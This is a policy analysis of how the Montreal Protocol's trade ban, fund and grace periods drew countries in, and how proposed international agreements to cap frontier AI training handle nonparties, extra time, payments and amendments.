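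If this is right, Kigali shows that a treaty can attract most states without an active trade ban when its early demands are light and it builds on institutions that already work. It is weaker evidence about the years around 1990, when the holdouts were outside the whole system and were expected to give up chemicals that their industries were just starting to make. It is also too early to tell whether members will stay once the cuts become expensive.

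### Results so far

World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat. All but one of the richer parties met their first two targets, a 10 per cent cut by 2019 and a 40 per cent cut by 2024. Almost all developing countries on the main timetable have kept to the freeze. The Secretariat expects the full schedule to prevent emissions equivalent to more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050 and up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

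In developing countries the peak came in 2022, before any of them had a limit, which the Ozone Secretariat calls a significant achievement. It may be one, since regulations and new equipment can reduce demand ahead of a deadline. But 2022 was also the last baseline year for most of these countries. As with the drop in CFC production in 1998, part of the fall may have happened only because importers could no longer raise the baseline by importing more.

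Some countries have gone over their limits. EIA (2025) found that 14 of the 122 countries with enough data had latest reported consumption above their baseline. The following June, it listed five: Albania, Armenia, Cabo Verde, Mali and Mongolia. Mali had reported consumption of more than five times its baseline. Some of these breaches may reflect bad records, because several governments have found mistakes in the figures used to calculate their baselines. Belize has asked to lower its baseline by two-thirds. Zambia and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines returned to compliance after the parties found them in breach in November 2025.

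The freeze has required little of most developing countries so far. EIA examined 84 national plans that the Fund had approved and found that 69, or 82 per cent, set a target for 2029 above the country's average use in 2020–22. Brazil's proposed plan is an example. Its baseline is equivalent to 72.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, but it used only 43.7 million in 2024. The 10 per cent cut due in 2029 would lower its limit to 65.6 million, so Brazil could increase its use by half and still comply. Thailand and Nigeria have offered to go further than the treaty requires by 2029. Of the eight plans from countries on the main timetable that the Fund's committee considered in June 2026, only Uganda's would clearly bring its use below its 2020–22 average.

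## Which devices brought countries in: theory and statistics

The Kigali Amendment attracted most of the world without a trade ban in force, but it could build on a system that every country had already joined. The original treaty had no such system to build on in 1987, and scholars disagree about why countries joined it. The economist Scott Barrett gives most weight to the ban on trade with nonparties. DeSombre credits the Multilateral Fund, at least for countries that could make their own CFCs. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the most important country, the United States, had good reason to make cuts regardless of what others did.

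### How a trade ban changes the choice

A country can refuse to join a treaty, or leave it after giving notice. To keep countries in, the parties have to threaten a penalty for staying out and be willing to impose it. They could threaten to resume their own use of CFCs if a country left. But *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (Barrett 1998), a study of the 1997 climate treaty, points out that such punishments also hurt the countries that impose them. A government that wants to save the ozone layer is unlikely to destroy more of it to punish a free rider, so the threat is hard to believe.

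In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), Barrett argues that trade restrictions make joining resemble a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the others are doing. Every country would still prefer that others pay to protect the ozone layer, but once enough countries have joined, staying out means losing trade with most of the world.

Take 101 equal countries. Cutting CFCs costs a country 3 units and its own cut is worth 1 to it, so joining costs a net 2. Trade with the other hundred is worth 10 in all, or 0.1 for each partner, and members do not trade with outsiders. If m of the other hundred are inside:

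- joining brings 0.1m from trade with members, minus 2;
- staying out brings 0.1 × (100 − m) = 10 − 0.1m from trade with other outsiders.

The country enjoys the benefit of the others' cuts either way, so that benefit drops out of the comparison. The gain from joining is

(0.1m − 2) − (10 − 0.1m) = 0.2m − 12

which is positive when m is greater than 60.

| Others inside (m) | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out | Gain from joining |
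|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 10 | −12 |
| 40 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| 60 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 80 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

This treaty has two stable outcomes, one with no members and one with all 101 countries. If nobody has joined, a country that joined alone would lose all its trade and also pay for its cut, so none joins. If more than 60 countries are members, each outsider does better by joining, and each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest, until all have joined. A country that then left would lose 8.

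Without the ban, a country trades with all hundred others whatever it does. Joining always costs it 2, so nobody joins.

Now suppose that each member receives a payment of 1. With the ban, the gain from joining becomes 0.2m − 11, so the threshold falls from 60 to 55. Without the ban, joining still leaves a country worse off by 1, so still nobody joins. A payment of more than 2 would bring countries in without a ban, but somebody has to provide the money, and each possible donor would rather leave that to the others. Barrett thinks the Protocol's payments shifted the problem in this way, from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere.

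### Getting past the threshold

The first countries to join such a treaty have the most to lose. An entry-into-force rule solves this by delaying both the cuts and the ban until enough countries have ratified. Suppose the treaty in the example starts only when 68 of the 101 countries, about two-thirds, have ratified. A country that ratifies early gives up nothing while it waits. Once the treaty starts, each member has 67 other members to trade with and is 1.4 better off staying than leaving (0.2 × 67 − 12). If the treaty started with 40 members instead, each would have only 39 others and would be 4.2 better off leaving, so the treaty would collapse.

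The Protocol's rule for entry into force gave more weight to consumption than to the number of countries, so as few as eleven could have met it. The rule still fits the logic reasonably well, because the largest users of CFCs were also the most important markets.

The same rule does much less without a trade ban, as Barrett argues about the Kyoto climate treaty. Suppose the threshold is still 68, there is no ban, and each country's cut is worth 1 to every other country. The 68th country to ratify sets off 67 other cuts, so it gains 67 and loses a net 2 from its own cut. The 69th changes no other country's behaviour, so it only loses the 2. The rule can therefore bring in the minimum number of members but gives no country a reason to join after that.

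Even with a ban, a government has to guess what other governments will do. In *Expectation-Driven Climate Treaties with Breakthrough Technologies*, Narita and Wagner (2011) examine a similar problem, where a new technology becomes more attractive as more countries adopt it. They find that this feature makes full cooperation stable but also harder to reach, because it makes countries less certain about what others will do. The United States probably reduced that uncertainty for the Protocol when it ratified in April 1988, after a unanimous Senate vote.

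The history fits the model only loosely. In the model, the remaining countries join quickly once the treaty takes effect, but most developing countries were still outside eighteen months later. This is partly because the harshest trade rules began only after a delay, and partly because real countries are not equal.

### When outsiders believe the threat

A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, says that leakage, the movement of production to nonparties, made the Protocol's ban credible. If CFC factories were going to move there, free riding would get worse, but the parties would also have a selfish reason to shut out the goods those factories made.

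Outsiders are also less likely to believe that a harsher punishment will be carried out, because it usually costs the punishers more. The Protocol's ban was fairly cheap for most parties because it covered a few chemicals and a short list of goods. Enthusiasm for the ban faded where it threatened to be expensive, as it did for British companies with plants in Taiwan.

The import ban applied to every nonparty from 1990, including China and India until they joined. Barrett's claim that the parties never had to impose the restrictions, because the threat was enough, is therefore too strong. But no large economy stayed out long enough to face the full ban.

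Barrett also argues that a punishment strong enough to stop countries leaving will deter cheating too. The worst a cheat can do is behave like an outsider, so the same punishment should be sufficient. He cites Russia, which agreed to cooperate after the parties hinted at trade restrictions, but Russia also had aid to lose. His argument also assumes that members will treat a cheat like an outsider, which the parties have been reluctant to do.

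### Countries that could do without the trade

The ban was weakest, as DeSombre argues, against countries like China and India that could make their own CFCs.

Suppose one of the 101 countries in the example is so self-sufficient that its trade with the other hundred is worth only 1. Even if all the others have joined, joining gains it 1 in trade and costs it 2, so it stays out however many countries join. A payment of 1.5 would turn that loss of 1 into a gain of 0.5. Without the ban, joining with the same payment would still mean a loss of 0.5. The ban therefore halves the payment needed to bring this country in, from just over 2 to just over 1.

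Barrett and DeSombre therefore disagree less than they first appear to. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), Barrett says the Protocol needed both payments and the trade ban, because the payments left developing countries no worse off for joining and the ban made them worse off for staying out.

He also thinks the payments made the ban fair. If a country gained nothing from a thicker ozone layer, cutting would cost it the full 3. Once every other country had joined, the ban would force it to join too, because it would get 7 as a member and nothing as an outsider. But it had 10 before the treaty, so without a payment of 3 it would be paying to solve a problem it does not have. This was a practical concern because ozone loss raises the risk of skin cancer mainly for light-skinned people. Sunstein (2007) observes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that countries where most people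 have darker skin may have seen relatively little to gain.

Another game-theory analysis, *Who will win the ozone game?*, argues that developing countries did not fully exploit their strong bargaining position over payments. It also calls the ten-year grace period a cause of instability, presumably because a country could trade and receive aid for ten years, then leave when its cuts were due. No country did so, which supports the view that the devices worked best together, since leaving would have meant losing the aid and facing the trade ban.

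### Did the United States need a reason to join?

For Sunstein, the Protocol succeeded mainly because the United States expected to gain so much from it. He reproduces estimates that EPA made at the time:

| | No controls | US makes the cuts alone | International agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the US ($ billion, 1985 prices) | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the US | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
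| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

On these figures, the United States would have gained about $65 for every dollar it spent, even if no other country had acted, so it had no reason to free ride. It stood to gain another $2.2 trillion if the rest of the world joined, which explains why it wanted a treaty and helps to explain why it eventually agreed to pay other countries. The Multilateral Fund's entire starting capital of $240 million was about 0.01 per cent of that extra gain.

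The estimates depend heavily on effects in the distant future. The EPA counted effects up to 2165 and projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer without controls, against 200,000 if the world halved its CFC use. It also used a low discount rate, so it valued benefits to later generations nearly as much as benefits today. With American cuts alone, ozone loss by 2100 would have been 49 per cent instead of 50, so much of the cuts' estimated value must have come from delaying the damage.

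Sunstein also gives a rough worldwide estimate, based on a 1997 Canadian study that stops at 2060, of 333,500 deaths avoided and about $1.1 trillion in benefits, at a cost of $235 billion. That is still an excellent bargain, but the ratio of benefits to costs is about 5 to 1 instead of 65 to 1.

Sunstein's argument holds if officials believed something like these numbers, even if the numbers were wrong, and there is good evidence that officials did believe them. In 1987 EPA wanted strict controls, while the White House budget office was sceptical. The President's Council of Economic Advisers then found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost, even on industry's own estimate. According to a senior participant, this study was a major breakthrough in the dispute. The Senate had also voted 80 to 2 for a resolution calling for a prompt cut of at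 least half.

The same approach also explains Europe's reluctance. CFC exports earned Britain substantial foreign currency, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest producers. European officials accused the Americans of "scare-mongering". By 1990 ICI saw a market for substitutes, and the European Community was pressing for a complete phase-out.

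National interest explains the founders better than the later members. Sunstein himself says that developing countries did not think cuts were worthwhile for themselves and needed payments to make them. He also thinks that many other countries would make large cuts only if they expected others to do the same. The original free-riding problem remained for those countries.

### DuPont and the substitutes

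DeSombre rejects a common version of the interest argument, that American companies already had substitutes and wanted a treaty to create a market for them. Some Europeans suspected this at the time. DuPont had developed replacements for CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s, but it stopped looking for other substitutes around 1980 and resumed only in 1986, when talks on the Protocol were under way. That year the American industry's main lobby group said that fully satisfactory replacements would not be available in the foreseeable future. DeSombre finds no sign that companies were secretly working on them.

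Sunstein, by contrast, attributes the American industry's change of position in 1986 partly to progress on substitutes, although he admits the reasons for the change remain unclear. Other possible motives include DuPont's concern for its public image, low profits on CFCs and the hope of beating foreign rivals in the market for substitutes. American companies also expected tighter domestic law and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same limits.

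DeSombre's account fits the dates better. In 1988, a year after the treaty was signed, companies including DuPont and AT&T announced competitively priced substitutes for CFCs in uses such as electronics and food packaging. More followed in the early 1990s. Many substitutes still cost far more than CFCs, and nobody would have invested heavily in them without some assurance that customers would have to buy them, which the treaty provided. Barrett adds that the companies making CFCs were also the best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed.

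The treaty then strengthened this incentive by letting the parties bring forward the end date for an old chemical once the treaty's expert panel had identified an alternative. A company that invented a substitute could therefore expect the parties to phase out the old chemical, its main competitor. Barrett thinks this worked because the limits were permanent and could be tightened, whereas the Kyoto treaty's first targets lasted only five years.

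DuPont's support also had limits. In 1986 it backed a freeze on CFCs, not a 50 per cent cut, and warned that unless an agreement was as broad as possible, other manufacturers would move production to countries outside it. Even a company with an interest in controls wanted something to prevent leakage, so its support cannot replace the trade ban as an explanation.

### How deep were the 1987 cuts?

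If governments promised only what they would have done anyway, wide membership needs little explanation. Barrett quotes the political scientist George Downs and colleagues, who argued in 1996 that countries usually comply with treaties because they avoid making deep commitments. Barrett adds that countries can free ride even with full membership, by agreeing on a treaty that requires too little of everyone.

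Some evidence suggests that the Protocol began this way. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in 1997 that many countries had reduced their CFC emissions before the treaty took effect, and by more than it required. They interpreted these cuts as voluntary. Sunstein largely agrees but notes that the talks may have caused some of the early reductions by spreading information and leading companies to expect limits. DeSombre goes further and considers the industrial change inconceivable without international rules.

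The negotiating positions offer another way to judge depth. The United States proposed cuts of 95 per cent, the European Community wanted a freeze, and they settled on 50 per cent. This measure is imperfect because negotiators exaggerate, and in 1983 the Americans had asked only for a ban on CFC sprays, which they already had at home. Still, it suggests that the 1987 terms changed European plans more than American ones.

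Murdoch and Sandler's finding concerns the early cuts by countries that already wanted to act, and it shows that the 1987 requirements were modest for them. It is much weaker evidence about the complete phase-out agreed in 1990, or about countries that were still building CFC plants.

### What the statistical tests found

Each explanation implies a different pattern of ratifications:

| Explanation | Who should join | A case that fits | A difficulty |
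|---|---|---|---|
| Trade ban | Importers of CFCs and exporters of goods containing them, once their main markets are inside | South Korea, 1992 | Few developing countries joined in the treaty's first eighteen months |
| Multilateral Fund | Developing countries with CFC plants, after the deal of June 1990 | China, 1991; India, 1992 | South Korea had little reason to expect money |
| National interest | Rich countries worried about skin cancer | United States, 1988 | Many countries with little to gain also joined |

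Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, analyzed which countries had ratified the Protocol using a correlated probit. An ordinary probit estimates how a country's features affect its probability of ratifying, and treats each country's decision as independent. A correlated probit allows the decisions to influence one another. If countries were free riding, ratification by others should have made a country less likely to ratify, because it could benefit from their cuts without making its own. If countries were responding to economic pressure, ratification by important trading partners should have made a country more likely to ratify.

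The economists rejected free riding as a motive for not ratifying. They also found little evidence that countries followed their largest trading partners and concluded that most countries acted without regard to what others did.

The second result counts against Barrett's argument, which depends on countries responding to their trading partners' membership, but does not refute it. A country's largest partners overall may not be the ones that sell it CFCs or buy its refrigerators. Governments could also see that most of the world was likely to join, so a particular partner's ratification gave them little new information.

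The first result supports Sunstein, but Barrett would also expect it. If a trade ban works, countries stop free riding, so a later test will find little of it. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how the same countries would have behaved under the same treaty without the ban.

Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, also used ratification dates. He models a treaty as a game in which every government decides in each period whether to join, while the net benefit of membership rises over time. One country's decision to join can speed up the others if membership becomes more attractive as more countries join, or slow them down if outsiders feel less need to act because others are solving the problem. Wagner estimates the direction and size of this effect for the Montreal Protocol, European trade agreements and German investment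 treaties. He presented earlier work on the Protocol as *Strategic Complementarity in a Dynamic Game of Timing* (2012). "Strategic complementarity" is the economists' term for cases where ratifications encourage one another.

Ratification dates contain more information than a list of members. A yes-or-no comparison made in 1993 treats a country that joined in 1988 the same as one that joined in 1992, even though they joined under very different conditions. But dates alone don't show whether a cluster of ratifications after June 1990 happened because countries were following one another or because they were all reacting to the Fund. Wagner has to separate these explanations by relying on his model's assumptions about how benefits grew.

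Even clear evidence that ratifications encouraged one another would not prove that the trade ban was responsible. A larger membership also makes substitutes cheaper, because more customers have to buy them, and makes staying out more embarrassing. Wagner uses his estimates to simulate different mechanisms, which is more informative than a simple correlation, but the results depend on whether his model is right.

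Davies and Naughton (2006) studied how 41 countries took part in 37 environmental treaties between 1980 and 1999. They used spatial econometrics, which measures how decisions in one place are related to decisions nearby. They found that neighbouring countries cooperated more, and that both richer and poorer countries were more likely to take part when OECD members did. This contrasts with the independence that Beron and colleagues found, but both results can be true because most of the 37 treaties dealt with problems other than ozone, and a pattern across all of them need not hold for the Protocol.

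### Devices that arrived together

The timing makes it difficult for any statistical method to isolate the effect of one device. Between 1990 and 1993 the trade rules came into force in stages, and the parties created the Fund and agreed to end CFC use. Meanwhile, substitutes were reaching the market and the scientific evidence was getting stronger. A country that joined in 1992 could have been responding to any of these changes, or to one announced but not yet in effect.

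Comparing different kinds of country gives a little evidence about which device mattered. The Fund cannot explain why richer countries joined, and the ban put more pressure on importers of CFCs than on producers. But these groups also differed in income, trade, skin-cancer risk and the strength of their environmental ministries, which could all affect when they ratified. There were also fewer than 200 countries, and only a handful of large developing producers, so we can learn little from statistics about why a country like China joined.

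For China and India, the negotiating record is therefore better evidence than the regressions. Both countries asked for money and joined after they were promised it. For small importers, the record is thinner. The trade ban is a plausible explanation for why they joined, but it is mostly inferred from their circumstances. The effect of the HFC trade ban due in 2033 should be easier to separate from the Fund's, but the few countries still outside will be a poor sample.

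## Proposed AI agreements that use the same devices

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several international agreements to limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The most detailed proposal borrows more from nuclear and chemical arms control than from the ozone treaty. But the drafters must still decide, as the ozone negotiators did, how to treat countries that stay outside, whether to offer some countries extra time or money, and how to change the limits later. One draft is much harsher on outsiders than the Montreal Protocol, and none of the proposals offers as much as the Protocol does to countries that need persuading.

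### A cap on training led by the United States and China

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Its fifteen articles are meant to stop anyone from building an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to control such a system, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt. They accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

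The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs, and sets three levels:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, it bans training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without permission.

Developers had already passed the cap when the draft appeared. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the cap. As precedents for a cap set below current levels, Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals.

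Inspectors cannot count calculations from outside a building, so the draft also controls the chips. Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under favourable conditions they perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second, which gives the following training times:

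- 10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week;
- 10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years.

A company with an undeclared cluster of the largest permitted size could easily reach the lower threshold, but would need two years to reach the banned level.

### Chips for members only

The draft's main measure against nonparties restricts what they can buy. Parties could normally sell AI chips to one another, as long as an international inspectorate tracked the sale. The inspectorate would normally refuse to allow sales of AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to nonparties. Parties would also need its permission to sell nonparties other advanced chips, including the processors in most phones and laptops.

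This goes well beyond the Protocol's trade ban, which covered a few groups of chemicals and six kinds of product. A country that imports its chips could lose much of its electronics industry by staying out. It could still rent AI chips in members' data centres and use existing AI models over the internet. Scher and colleagues mention that members could cut off this access, but their text does not include that measure. An outsider that only wanted to use AI would therefore lose less than one that wanted to build it.

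The draft also allows force, which the Protocol never did. Any party could take "Protective Actions" against a state that appeared to be building superintelligence, whether or not that state had joined. In most cases parties should try sanctions and visa bans first, but as a last resort they could use cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. Its precedents include the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

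For the restrictions on chip sales, Scher and colleagues cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the West's Cold War export controls against the communist bloc, and American controls on AI chips. They mention the Montreal Protocol elsewhere, as an example of Congress changing domestic law to carry out a treaty, but they do not cite its Article 4. This is a missed opportunity, because the Cold War controls were designed to hold rivals back, whereas Article 4 let outsiders regain their trade by joining. The draft tries to do the same, and its commentary describes access to chips as an incentive to join.

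Scher and colleagues handle Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, more neatly than the ozone negotiators did. They suggest copying the arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles.

American chip export controls already restrict some of the same trade. According to Scher and colleagues, by November 2025 these controls covered AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment and applied to dozens of countries. Enforcement was poor, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, which was also developing its own chip industry. Even 100,000 H100s working together could exceed the draft's training cap in under three hours.

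These controls differ from the Protocol's nonparty measures because no agreement exists that a targeted country could join to escape them. The United States could turn them into such a measure by offering to lift them for countries that accepted limits on training. The offer would be valuable only while those countries could not get comparable chips elsewhere.

### Two countries in charge

The United States and China would control every lasting change to the agreement. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could add others later. An amendment would take effect as soon as the Council agreed to it, without ratification. Other parties could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote.

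The inspectorate could propose new training limits, which either Council member could veto. In an emergency, its director could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

The Protocol's adjustments also bind countries that voted against them, but they can change only the controls on listed chemicals and need support from both rich and developing countries. The AI draft would let two governments rewrite any article for everyone else.

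Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can act quickly, and that no agreement will work unless both countries support it. The second point is right and justifies giving those two countries a veto, but it doesn't justify denying every other country a vote. A government that disliked an amendment could leave after twelve months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. It would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment.

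The veto is also less protective than it looks. Scher and colleagues value it as a defence against pressure to relax the limits. But they also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need:

- about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year;
- about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years;
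- about 1.2 × 10²² after four years.

A few months later it would fall below the level at which developers need permission. A fixed limit therefore gets looser every year, and a country that wanted weaker rules could get them by vetoing every update. The draft tries to prevent this by restricting research into better training methods, but inspectors would find research harder to monitor than chips.

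### No extra time and no fund

The draft has no grace period. Every party would have 120 days to move its large chip clusters into declared facilities, although the search for the smallest ones is expected to take two years, according to an appendix.

The AI draft would also make it hard for countries without a chip industry to catch up. The Montreal Protocol let developing countries expand CFC production for a decade, but under the AI draft, a country that wanted to start making AI chips would need the Council's unanimous approval to import the equipment, even from another party. Scher and colleagues fear that a country could join, build a chip industry with other members' help and then leave. Their concern is reasonable, but the rule would also protect the position of existing chip producers.

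Countries would also receive no money for joining. Council members would pay for the inspectorate. Governments could buy chips from their owners or subsidise electricity for owners who moved their chips to a monitored site, but those payments would stay within each country. The draft's plan for the years before the agreement mentions "pooled resource mechanisms" that would let countries benefit from AI without building their own, but gives no details.

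Scher and colleagues expect most states to join because the two leading AI powers would ask them to. Members would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, and reluctant countries might face sanctions. This approach could well persuade small countries that import their chips. It seems less likely to persuade a large country that wants its own AI industry, because that country would give up more and get no compensation.

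### Barring trade with uncertified countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and others, 2023) proposed a closer equivalent of the ozone trade ban. As *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes the proposal, a new International AI Organisation would certify countries that met international standards. To be certified, a country would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

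Each newly certified country would close another market to uncertified countries, so the ban would be weak at first and grow stronger as more countries joined, as under Article 4. Scholefield and colleagues therefore think it would be a powerful incentive if countries such as the United States and China adopted it.

They support the idea with a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. The finding about enforcement is relevant, but the one about trade is weaker support. Governments may comply with trade treaties because they profit from them, and that motive may not apply to a safety treaty with a trade penalty.

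Scholefield and colleagues also compare the proposal to the European Union's AI Act, which keeps noncompliant AI systems out of the European market. Under the Act, a company can sell in Europe if its system complies, whatever its own government does, whereas the proposal would certify countries and so put the pressure on governments. Later writers have kept parts of the idea. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas (2024) suggest market access as a reward for joining a broad framework convention on AI, while Scher and colleagues would restrict trade in chips instead of AI products.

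### A treaty that leaves out its own incentives

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals made since 2023 and recommended their own treaty. It would require audits of developers whose models exceeded a certain amount of training computation. Government AI safety institutes would test each model during development, and if they found the risk unacceptable, the country concerned would have to ensure that development paused. Other auditors would check the developer's security and management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power they used.

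The review discusses three ways to attract members:

- **Joint research.** Countries could pool money and talent in an international laboratory.
- **Benefit sharing.** Members could give AI resources and technology to countries that are behind. Leading countries might accept this because it could expand the market for their products.
- **Trade.** Members could restrict trade with outsiders, as Trager and others propose.

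Scholefield and colleagues say that an agreement may need incentives to be effective, and consider benefit sharing and trade the most promising ones. Yet their recommended treaty includes neither. It also has no grace period or fund, and would not exempt an international laboratory from the rules. They say the United States and China would have to join, but the only motive they offer for joining is concern about the risk. They do recommend that companies report harm caused by AI, hoping that evidence of real incidents would build support.

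The safety institutes would set and revise the threshold. This could be faster than having governments ratify each change, but the proposal includes no rule for what happens if the institutes disagree. China also had no official national institute when the review appeared, although five Chinese bodies together did similar work.

Agreeing on a threshold would be difficult too. Those in the reviewed proposals range from 10²¹ operations, suggested by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵, suggested by the campaign group PauseAI, a ten-thousandfold difference. Miotti and Wasil propose that countries meet at least once a year to revise the limit. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think revisions might be needed every couple of months.

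### Limits first, conditions for lifting them later

Most of these proposals assume that the limits will eventually end, but give little detail on how. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for guidance in earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone. None of these treaties listed conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. They dealt mainly with countries that wanted to leave early.

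The withdrawal clauses in these treaties have had mixed results. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members still do not recognise the withdrawal. No party has ever left the Vienna Convention or the Montreal Protocol.

Finke borrows the Vienna Convention's two stages, research first and limits later, but reverses them. He would have governments limit AI training at once and work out later when it would be safe to relax the limits. He reasons that ozone loss was slow and fairly steady, while AI development is fast and accelerating.

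He assumes that the members of NATO and China sign a cap on training, and that some weaker but still capable countries stay out. The agreement would then work as follows:

- The limits last five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing them. These must deal with AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society.
- If the parties cannot agree on the conditions in time, they may extend the limits for two years or let the agreement end.
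- A party can leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events justify it.

The notice period is short so that a party can resume training before a nonparty overtakes it. Finke imagines a nonparty that has bought enough chips to match the leading countries and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice when construction began could resume training in time.

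The Protocol put outsiders at a disadvantage, whereas Finke's proposal mainly lets members respond by leaving quickly if outsiders catch up. He expects members to press other countries to sign, but he specifies no trade ban, extra time or payments. A quick exit would make the agreement easier to join, since no government would have to trust the others for long, but it would also make members less certain that the others would stay. Finke would drop the exit clause if no outsider could catch up. Strict limits on chip sales to nonparties, like those in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would therefore weaken the case for it.

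The five-year term is a bigger problem. If an extension needs everyone's consent, any country can end the limits by refusing. Finke himself warns that developers who expected a fixed limit to expire could spend the time preparing to expand. Barrett's criticism of the Kyoto climate treaty's five-year targets applies here.

The three complete proposals compare as follows:

| | US–China cap (2025) | Treaty based on audits (2025) | Five-year cap (2026) |
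|---|---|---|---|
| Measures against nonparties | Restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment; force as a last resort | None | Unspecified pressure to join |
| Extra time for some countries | None | None | None |
| Fund for countries that join | None | None | None |
| Who can change the limits | The United States and China | AI safety institutes | The parties, or a chosen group of them |

### The British plan and Amodei's proposed law

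Britain wants to negotiate an AI agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Prime Minister Andy Burnham saw Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries must unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

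The planned "Manchester Compact" would call for incident reports, safety checks by independent bodies and a way for people to intervene, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). None of these is a nonparty measure, a grace period or a fund. They also do not limit training, so outsiders would have less to avoid and such devices would be less necessary. In that respect the plan resembles the Vienna Convention.

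Starting with cooperation worked for ozone, but Finke's objection about speed applies to using that approach for AI. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's own AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

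Some company leaders also want to slow down. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured a slower pace at the World Economic Forum in 2026 but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

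Amodei opposes a general pause. The duties he outlines would fall on companies and include no grace period or fund for other countries. A national law of this kind could still help an international agreement if companies facing tighter rules at home wanted their foreign competitors to face the same limits, as happened with CFCs.

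## How far AI resembles ozone

DeSombre ended her study of the Montreal Protocol by urging care in drawing lessons from it for other treaties. The chemicals it controlled were few, human-made and mostly confined to industry. The rich countries that worried most about ozone had also done most of the damage, so they could act on their concern by regulating their own companies. She thought other treaties could reproduce some of these advantages with effort. AI lacks several of these advantages, although its supply chain is even more concentrated than the CFC industry was.

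### What supporters and critics say

Supporters of the analogy mostly want to borrow the treaty's incentives. In the discussion under the Effective Altruism Forum essay *What AI governance can learn from climate*, its author draws two lessons from the Protocol. The first is that governments should set measurable capability thresholds for deciding whether a company may release a model. The second is that countries that stay out of an agreement should face penalties, such as losing access to markets. The author contrasts this with the Paris climate agreement, which countries can leave without penalty. Finke notes that the United States has used that agreement's exit clause twice. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) adds technology transfer and financial help, which could reassure countries that fear safety rules would leave them behind. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story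 of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) recommends a similar mix of rewards and penalties for computer security.

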